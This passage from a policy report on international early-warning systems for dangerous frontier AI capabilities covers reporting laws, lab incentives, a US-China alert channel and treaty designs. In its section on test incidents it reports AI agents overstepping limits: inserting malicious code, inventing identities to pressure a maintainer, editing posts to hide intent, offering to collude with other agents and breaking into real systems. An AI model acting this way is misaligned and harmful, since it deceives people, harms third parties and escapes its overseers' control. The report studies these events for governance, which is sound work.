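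O'Brien and colleagues' proposal covers only the United States, though they name China and Britain as the next priorities. An international version would need an office in each country to receive reports, and a form that all the offices accept. Each report would have to state which governments may see it. Pistillo and Stix's zones, which tighten secrecy as a model approaches a red line, could be used to decide this. Companies would also need legal protection abroad for what they disclose, because protection from prosecution in the United States may not apply in Europe. A researcher in Nairobi who finds a dangerous ability in a Chinese model would need somewhere to report it, whichever government has jurisdiction over the developer.

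### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require developers to report incidents involving frontier models, though New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The European code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
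| EU code of practice | The same, by type of harm | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As above |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services (for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police) |
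| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, including death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

A dangerous test result alone is not an incident under any of these rules. In August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. That result alone would not have triggered any of the reporting deadlines, because nobody had died and no infrastructure had failed, but OpenAI announced it anyway.

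California's clause on deception comes closest to a warning because it does not require an injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. However, it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, although developers would most likely notice it first in those tests.

Information about capabilities reaches governments by slower routes. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10²⁵-operation compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies that have signed the code of practice also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks, with test results, normally by the time they release it. In California, developers with annual revenue above $500 million send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally,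 by default every three months. On AISI's February trend, the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows by more than half in three months, so a summary can be badly out of date when it arrives.

New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the law's definition of catastrophic risk centres on single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. All developers of such models must report incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later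 ones, and says a law in Illinois also starts in 2027. New York's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce the state's law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

These duties were not designed to inform other countries. California may pass incident reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government. But the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement. Even American states may need a way to exchange what they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Using an existing channel would be quicker than building one, and governments could look for existing channels between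 countries too.

The simplest legal change would be to add a capability trigger. Developers would have to report, within 72 hours for example, that a model had crossed one of their own published thresholds or that they could no longer rule this out. A company could avoid reporting by setting its thresholds high or testing less, so a regulator would need the power to challenge the thresholds and set a minimum schedule of tests.

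### Why laboratories may hold back

A laboratory that reports a dangerous capability reveals how capable its model is and gains little in return. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies feared that a recipient with weak security might leak trade secrets and damage their reputation. New York partly addresses this concern by exempting incident reports from its public records law, but the exemption also keeps the reports from outside researchers who might notice a pattern or an error. Publishing a short summary after a delay would allow some of this outside review.

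Liability is harder to deal with, because a report is also evidence that the company knew about a danger. If reporting creates legal risk and ignorance does not, the company's safest legal course is to test less. O'Brien and colleagues recommend copying a 2015 American law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. The protection should cover only the act of reporting. A developer that reports a danger and then releases the model without adequate safeguards should still be liable for any resulting harm.

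The same report describes some unusual legal risks for testers. A model might work out nuclear secrets on its own, and a person who prompts it to do so could commit a crime by receiving them. Testers might also have to make an illegal substance to prove that a model's design for it works. The American agreements reduce this problem by allowing tests in classified settings, where cleared staff can handle such material. But classification makes the results harder to send abroad. A warning about biological weapons that only Americans with clearance can read will not help a laboratory inspector in Seoul, so the tester would have to write a version without the sensitive details at the same time.

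Giving testers a copy of a model's weights raises the risk of theft, because every extra place that holds them is another target, and a national institute would be an attractive one for foreign spies. Testers can avoid most of this risk by using the model on the developer's servers, which is enough for everything except some work on the model's internals. But the developer can then see the test questions. Secure-computing arrangements like the one Google DeepMind piloted in August can hide the questions from the developer, at least for simple tests.

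A public warning can also help attackers by showing them what is possible and what to look for. This is the best argument for telling defenders first. But the warning will not stay secret for long once thousands of people are repairing software because of it, and a small hospital that is not told early stays exposed for longer. Governments could publish advice on what to fix before they disclose how capable the model is.

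### Sharing between companies

Laboratories could warn each other directly, which might be quicker than going through a government. If one company finds that a new training method gives models a dangerous ability, its competitors may be weeks away from the same result. But American competition law makes companies cautious about contacting their rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies even if they would win. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. That same year, the two American competition agencies withdrew their joint guidance, which had accepted that rivals sometimes need to collaborate.

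The risk under competition law depends on what the companies do. Sharing test methods is fairly safe, since it reveals little about prices or plans. Telling a rival about an unreleased model's abilities is riskier because it reveals what product is coming. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a threshold is the riskiest. Even if their motive is safety, competitors who agree to delay their products are restricting output, which competition law exists to prevent.

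Felstead proposes that Congress adapt existing legal protections for information sharing and joint research, and that regulators publish guidance. Companies might use a broad exemption to keep out smaller rivals in the name of safety. A narrow exemption could cover only listed dangers and require companies to keep a record for regulators. A warning system can also avoid most of the problem by having each laboratory report separately to a government office, which then decides what to tell the others. That way, the competitors never make an agreement with each other.

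The main existing channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members. In March 2025 the Forum announced that members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Felstead notes that very few details of how this works are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member has ever used it to warn the others about a new model. The Forum can help companies build trust and common formats, but no government receives the information automatically, so governments should not assume that a warning given there will reach them.

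### When the test itself causes an incident

An incident in July 2026 gave laboratories another reason for caution. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave seven models a hacking challenge with their cyber filters off. The models had open internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

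In the worst of the 19 unauthorised actions, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented worse.

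AISI's own set-up contributed to the agents' behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and the runs were not monitored live. AISI also acknowledged that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. But some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed, so bad design explains only part of the behaviour.

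Other testers had similar failures. OpenAI reported that its model had put attack code on a public server during the AISI test, though the set-up did not work. The next day Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, told OpenAI about a separate incident during Irregular's own hacking puzzles. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that in one case the made-up company name in a test matched a real internet domain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

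Developers now have to consider that an outside tester using their model with the filters off could harm a third party, and that they could share the blame. So far the visible response has been tighter conditions for testing. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will review its procedures for outside tests, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run. Refusing all outside testers would not solve the problem, because laboratories' own tests can go wrong in the same ways.

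By the end of September, AISI had resumed most evaluation after its pause in high-risk testing. It had limited internet access, started monitoring runs in real time, and reassessed how it designs tests and test environments, with help from the NCSC. AISI (2026) later stated that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is the right standard for any institute that asks for a model without safeguards, and laboratories could reasonably require an outside inspection before handing one over.

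Under tighter controls, a model that can't download tools may score lower than a real attacker would with the same model. Institutes could reduce this gap by keeping local copies of common tools inside the test network. The pause, which lasted about two months, was also a problem because OpenAI released its first Critical model during it. AISI still managed to test that model, but a warning system should have a second institute with access already arranged, in case an accident stops the first from testing.

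### Models that no agreement covers

Most access agreements and legal duties focus on release, but AISI warned in October that risks were emerging earlier, during development. A model that never reaches the public can still be stolen, or take harmful actions while employees use it. CAISI has tested unreleased models, but only those that developers chose to provide. A better trigger for these obligations would be the start of internal use, or a set increase in training compute, since a company can postpone a release indefinitely and keep using the model.

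Once an openly downloadable model is published, institutes need no permission to run it without safeguards, fine-tune it and study its internals, but a warning can no longer stop it from spreading. AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 left only four days to persuade Moonshot to delay publication. Developers of such models should give testers the weights several weeks before publication. Institutes outside the developer's country need this notice as much as its own government does.

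Small developers can fall below the legal thresholds. A specialised tool for designing proteins or viruses may need far less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its makers may be a university group with no revenue. O'Brien and colleagues' second worked example is an improvement to an open biological design tool, where reports let governments track progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures. AISI has examined whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can do so reliably, restricting access to the original tool gives much less protection than its makers might hope.

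Institutes have to gather their own information about developers who haven't signed an agreement. They can test any public service as a customer, though with its safeguards on and subject to its terms. They can also listen to employees and independent researchers. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to publish a procedure for receiving outside reports and want the law to protect whistleblowers, which California's SB 53 now does for some employees. A government with a large market can make access a condition of selling there, as the EU's AI Act in effect does. That condition doesn't constrain a developer who doesn't need the government's market, and it doesn't give the government control over copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

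## Sending warnings between governments and acting on them

Once an institute trusts a result enough to issue a warning, the warning has to reach someone in another government who can act on it. Allies already exchange research findings and have issued a joint public warning. The United States and China have agreed to open a channel, but only for incidents. No governments have publicly agreed on what they would do if another country's institute told them that a model had crossed a threshold.

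### What an alert should contain

A useful alert has six parts, which the table shows for Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that AISI and CAISI tested in July. The results and publication date are real, but the requested action and sharing limits are invented.

| Part | Why the recipient needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | To find out whether anyone in the country uses it | Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, in the version tested in July 2026 |
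| Capability | To work out who is exposed | Took over a simulated company network with no defenders, once in ten attempts |
| Confidence | To match the response to the evidence | Two institutes tested together; the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45% |
| Who has access | To know how much time is left | Anyone, once Moonshot publishes the weights, planned by 27 July |
| Action requested | To start work without waiting for a meeting | Tell hospitals and local councils to install overdue security updates before that date |
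| Limits on onward sharing | To know whom to tell | Cyber agencies may pass on the advice but not the test transcripts |

How urgent an alert is depends largely on who can use the model. If only the developer's staff can use it, other countries have time to prepare, unless someone steals it. They have less time if paying customers can use it. Once the weights are public, the alert can only help people protect themselves.

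Alerts also need a reference number and a named contact, because the facts can change within days. OpenAI changed how GPT-6.2 Astra handled requests about biological screening while SecureBio was still testing it, so anyone who sent an alert after the first result would have had to correct it before launch.

Computer security teams already limit onward sharing with a simple system called the Traffic Light Protocol. A red label restricts a message to the people who received it, amber to their organisations and clients who need to know, and green to the wider security community. Anyone may publish a message marked clear. Intelligence services are stricter and require a recipient to get the sender's consent before passing anything on. This makes services more willing to share, but it can delay warnings. If Britain told Australia about an American model, Australia might need Britain's consent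 to tell Kenya, and Britain might need America's. Intelligence reports often include a "tear line" to avoid this delay. The text below the line leaves out the sensitive details, and the recipient can share it widely without asking.

### Who should hear first

Every additional recipient can act on an alert, but can also leak it. If each government had an independent 3% chance of leaking, an alert sent to five governments would have a 14% chance of leaking, and one sent to thirty would have a 60% chance. This growing risk is the main reason to inform people in stages.

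The developer and its own government's security staff should get the warning first, because they can restrict the model or guard it better. Close allies with cleared staff come next and need the full evidence so that their institutes can check it. Other governments and operators of exposed systems, such as hospitals, software makers and companies that make DNA to order, then need advice on what to fix and by when, but not the test transcripts. The public would normally hear last.

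The drawback is that the countries least able to respond get the least notice. A Kenyan hospital may run the same software as a British one but have fewer people to maintain it. Governments could limit this unfairness with a deadline. For example, the advice on what to fix could go to every government seven days after the first alert, unless the sender gave a reason to wait.

A rival government is harder to place. Its hospitals are just as exposed, but its laboratories may be trying to build the same model.

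### What allies share

On 25 May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed a memorandum of understanding between AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the institutes will share information on frontier AI capabilities, including how people could use them in cyberattacks. They will also share research findings, work together on how to test models, and possibly exchange staff. Staff exchanges could make warnings more effective, because officials are more likely to believe an alarming result if they have seen how the other institute works. But the announcement mentions no deadline for passing on a dangerous result and no duty to act on one.

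The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 was a different kind of sharing, in which five countries' security agencies published a common judgement about where the technology was heading. Stanciuc reported that they expected frontier models to "exceed current industry expectations" and thought models capable of serious cyber harm were months away from public release. The forecast was about right, since OpenAI released its first Critical model about ten weeks later. The warning gave hospital managers a good reason to update their software, but the passages Stanciuc quotes concern frontier models in general and give no date to be ready by.

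The memorandum lets specialists exchange detailed findings in private, and the joint statement gave a public message the backing of five governments. Both are useful in a warning system, but neither provides a prompt private alert about a particular model to officials who can act on it. The intelligence services may well send each other such alerts, but countries outside the alliance can't count on receiving them.

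### The planned channel between the United States and China

President Trump and President Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The idea of an alert channel became public on 20 September, when the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026).

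At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to the channel and to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries.

On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

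Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. By early December neither government had announced that the channel was working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

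The two governments have described these events differently.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | A proposed "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security | Talks on issues "relating to AI" |
| Washington summit, statements of 25 and 26 September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting again by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", meeting again in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" |
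| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails"; humans involved in major military decisions | More communication and coordination on AI safety risks; AI always under human control |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both September statements, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, keeps "AI". The difference is probably a matter of political taste, but it could cause trouble if a cheap, ordinary model did serious damage and one side argued that no "super intelligence" was involved.

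The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for coordination against AI's safety risks but does not mention the channel. The omission suggests that the channel matters more to Bessent than to the officials who wrote the Chinese summary. It doesn't mean that China has withdrawn, since China had already confirmed the channel in September.

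Most of the practical details are undecided or at least unpublished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments would report, or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models, which leaves a gap for models with public weights. If criminals in a third country used a copy of Kimi K3 to attack an American power company, China might reasonably say it knew nothing about the attack.

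The channel's larger limitation as an early-warning system is that it covers incidents but not test results. If CAISI found that an American model could help people make a new biological weapon, the September agreement would not require the United States to tell China before someone used it. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects comes closer to early warning. It would cover methods rather than findings, but could help each side judge the other's findings if they ever shared them.

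### Would the channel prevent a misunderstanding?

A June 2026 incident illustrates the case for a warning channel between governments. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack. If the same model had entered a Chinese government network, Chinese officials would have seen an American intrusion and had no way of knowing that nobody had ordered it.

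*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave the US or Chinese government minutes to judge what was happening. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for reporting incidents, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

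Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two governments can set up such a channel without trusting each other first, as long as they accept that both are vulnerable. He thinks named contacts, emergency procedures and an agreed way of classifying incidents would help to establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

Sceptics doubt that anyone would use a warning channel between the United States and China. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the two countries could easily set up the channel but questions whether they would use it effectively.

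Relations over AI are also bad. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models' output, which China denied. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Each side has reason to see the talks as a way to gather intelligence. In July former American officials told Chow (2026) that the talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read that would be careful about what to send.

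A government has a selfish reason to report that it caused an intrusion by accident if the other government has already seen the intrusion and might retaliate. It has much less reason to report an accident that the other government hasn't noticed. A warning channel is therefore most likely to help with visible incidents, where the danger of mistaking an accident for an attack is also greatest.

Even then, the recipient has to believe the message. A government that had attacked deliberately could use the channel to claim that a model had escaped. A notice would be more convincing if it came with logs of what the model did and instructions for shutting out its remaining copies, since these are useful to the victim and hard to invent quickly. But that information belongs to a company, and Harjani points out that the private sector has no role in the plan so far. California normally gives developers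 15 days to report an incident, so a government could hear from its own laboratory too late to send a warning in the first hour.

### Which incidents should trigger an international alert

The two governments could base their list of reportable events on existing work. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* sets out eight checks for an official to go through in order.

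1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope? Military uses, for example, are not.
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control of a model? If so, the official alerts other countries at once, before anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Should the official assess it alone or as part of a pattern of related events?
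5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
6. If it is below the severity threshold, do countries need to work together to stop it spreading?
7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences in other countries?
8. If it did no harm, did it reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share?

The third check matters most for early warning. A developer that discovers that its weights were stolen will probably never see what the thief does with them. If the rules require proof of harm, the report will come from the victims, when it is too late to contain the theft. The last check would cover near misses like the one during AISI's hacking tests in July, which other institutes running similar tests needed to know about.

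Gomez and Machado compared their checks with European and Californian law and found other ways rules can miss incidents. Some rules apply only to single events, so they don't cover a campaign of many small manipulations. Others depend on legal questions that nobody can settle quickly, such as whether an incident infringes laws that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and Machado recommend agreeing beforehand on measurable substitutes for such questions. They also found that some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems and were discovered only through intelligence work and journalism.

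The second check would cause problems between the United States and China. In the first hour of an intrusion, officials may not know whether the other side's military is responsible, and they need to ask. A channel between rivals should accept reports of any serious incident and leave the question of scope until later.

### Lessons from the nuclear hotline and disease reporting

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone. Written messages gave translators time to be accurate and left both sides with a record. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, so each side knew that the line worked and that someone was at the other end.

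The hotline proved useful in the Middle East war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American naval ship, the USS Liberty, Washington used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid, so that Soviet commanders would not think the aircraft were joining the war. An AI channel would serve a similar purpose, but a government may not know what a company's model is doing, whereas American leaders knew where they had sent their aircraft.

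Later agreements specified when the two sides had to make contact. Under a 1971 agreement, each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that exchange routine notices, such as advance warning of missile launches. Al-Sayed (2026) suggests in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that an AI channel could follow this model if it avoids the original's limitations.

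Routine notices seem the most useful feature to copy. Staff who exchange messages every week learn each other's formats and know whom to ask. Such notices can also survive bad relations. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it stopped sending the data the treaty required but said it would continue to announce missile launches. An AI channel could begin with similar notices, such as notice of a large cyber test that might be mistaken for an attack.

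Disease reporting is a better model for warning many countries at once. The International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote after the SARS epidemic, bind nearly every country. Health officials answer four questions about an outbreak:

- Could its effect on public health be serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread to other countries?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

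If officials answer yes to any two of the four questions, their government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. They can answer the questions on the first day, without knowing how many people will die. A few diseases, including smallpox, always require a report, much like the immediate triggers Gomez and Machado propose for AI.

Clear rules have not prevented late reports. China's first known SARS case was in November 2002, before the current regulations, and its government reported the outbreak to the WHO the following February. Under them, the WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO could ask because the regulations allow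 it to act on unofficial reports. An early-warning system for AI needs the same power, so that a tip from a researcher or journalist can start an inquiry when a government stays silent.

Governments report late partly because prompt reporting can hurt their economies. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within two days other countries were banning flights from southern Africa. If a government reports a dangerous model from one of its own companies, other countries could likewise ban the company's products. Governments that receive such warnings could promise not to ban a model for a fixed period, such as 30 days, if its developer reported the problem promptly and was fixing it. The promise would have exceptions, but it would still benefit governments that report honestly.

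### Deciding on the response beforehand

A timely alert may achieve nothing if officials start debating their response only after reading it. With an if-then commitment, the response is decided in advance. The commitment specifies a capability and the safeguards that must be in place if a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must delay. The laboratories' safety frameworks largely take this form.

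Two governments could make the same kind of promise to each other. For example, they might agree to act if both their institutes find that a model can take over a well-secured network and its developer is about to publish the weights. Within 48 hours, the government that received the alert would tell hospitals and power companies to install overdue security updates. The government that sent the alert would ask the developer to postpone publication by 30 days.

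People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still sign such an agreement. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away gives up little by signing, because the promise takes effect only if a model has it. But the promise also gives a government or company a reason not to look for the capability, or to argue that a test did not quite show it. Nobody will know whether the response works until somebody practises it. A yearly exercise with an invented alert would show whether the phone numbers were current and whether anyone had the authority to make the request.

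A response gains more time when more developers take part. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* and estimated that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

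Competition alone could explain much of the difference. Suppose one company would reach a dangerous capability ten days before its nearest rival. If only the first company pauses for six weeks, the capability arrives ten days later. If both pause, it arrives six weeks later. Pausing alone can still be worthwhile if the company uses the time to improve its security, which makes its next model harder to steal. But a lone pause gives hospitals and governments hardly any extra time to prepare.

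*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain work and notify other developers, who should pause related work too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. Companies that agreed to this among themselves would take a considerable risk under American competition law.

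*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would put governments in charge of the pause, with a finding by national institutes stopping a model's development. The treaty would apply to any model, ideally including military ones, trained with more than a set amount of computing. The institutes would set this threshold. Thresholds in earlier proposals reviewed in the paper range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

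Institutes would test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its internals. If they found that it posed an unacceptable risk, the countries in the treaty would have to ensure that its development paused. To detect cheating, governments would track sales of AI chips, require cloud companies to report how much computing their customers use, look for undeclared data centres and carry out inspections. Scholefield and colleagues think that the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

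The proposal does not make clear what should happen when the institutes can neither rule out an unacceptable risk nor establish one. It requires them to be convinced that a model does not pose such a risk, but it requires a pause when they determine that it does. OpenAI's Astra was one of these unclear cases in August. Pausing whenever there is doubt may soon stop most frontier models, since tests can seldom prove that an ability is absent, but waiting for proof may mean pausing too late. A short automatic pause for further tests, with a fixed end date, would be a reasonable compromise.

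Countries would also have to accept each other's safety findings. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. China would then have to rely on CAISI's finding that an American model was safe, and the United States would have to rely on a Chinese institute's findings about Moonshot's models. Inspectors can count chips and check whether a training run has stopped, but these checks don't show whether the other country's testers did their best to find dangers.

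The politics are unfavourable for now. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he opposed strong regulations that seek to "control and suppress" the technology. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty may require the public and policymakers to see the risk differently, and that people may respond only to evidence of actual harm. They therefore recommend starting with incident reports. On that reasoning, the planned channel could help build support for stronger measures, even though it would not provide early warning.

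### Could a warning speed up the race?

A government that warns a rival about a dangerous capability also tells it that the capability is achievable. This is valuable to the rival, whose laboratories can then fund an approach they might otherwise have thought hopeless. Pistillo and Stix answer the same worry about companies by arguing that developers can report to a national institute in confidence. That answer is convincing within one country but much weaker between rivals, because the government that receives the alert may want its own laboratories to catch up.

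However, rivals often know already. Developers advertise their models' abilities, and OpenAI published its concerns about Astra before releasing the model. Leading laboratories also tend to work on similar things. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, far too soon for the announcement to have prompted OpenAI to build it.

The objection is much more serious for an unreleased model whose developer has found a new way to train it. Governments can reduce the danger by controlling what they send and when. A hospital's defenders need to know which kinds of systems a model can break into and how to protect them, but not how the model was trained, how much computing power that took or which laboratory did it. Governments could send a rival government the same defensive advice shortly before the model's release, when the rival would soon learn of the capability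 anyway.

A warning would still reveal some information. An urgent request to repair a particular kind of software suggests that somebody has a model that can attack it. The sender has to weigh that disclosure against the harm that silence could cause, which depends on the danger. A hacking capability in a closely guarded model may be worth keeping quiet for a few weeks while software makers prepare repairs. If a model with public weights can help people make a biological weapon, secrecy protects very little because the rival government can download the model too. An outbreak that begins in one country can also reach the other within days.

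## Who could run a shared system

A shared system would need somebody to receive each model, choose the testers, decide whether a result shows that the model has crossed a capability threshold, and tell other governments. National institutes and laboratories now do parts of this work, mostly by choice, and no organisation is responsible for the whole. Governments could give the job to the national institutes, to a consortium of developers and outside evaluators, to an inspection agency created by treaty, or to a body linked to the United Nations.

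### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, carries the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government published the statement the next day, when Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The signatories made three requests:

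- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

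The request to UN members comes close to a call for shared early warning, because states would meet when a model reached a capability threshold, without waiting for an incident. It leaves open who would set the thresholds and measure models against them, and how soon states would meet.

The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States and China, which build most frontier models, did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

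France, Japan and the United Kingdom did sign a separate text seven weeks later, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It lists nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI but not Google. The signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They also saw value in sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include test results as well as incidents.

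However, the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline for sending an alert and named nobody to receive one. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. That criticism is fair, although the text became slightly stronger as more states joined. The six-state version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, and the later Dutch copy adds verification.

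Eight of the Network's ten members have signed at least one of the two texts. Australia, Canada, the European Union (through the Commission), Kenya and Singapore signed one in September, and France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the other in Paris. The United States and South Korea signed neither.

### Four designs compared

The proposals leave many details open, so the table shows the most likely arrangement under each design.

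| | Network of national institutes | Consortium of developers and evaluators | Treaty agency with inspectors | UN-linked body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Institutes that have access to the model | Accredited outside evaluators | National evaluators, checked by the agency | Scientists and institutes from several regions |
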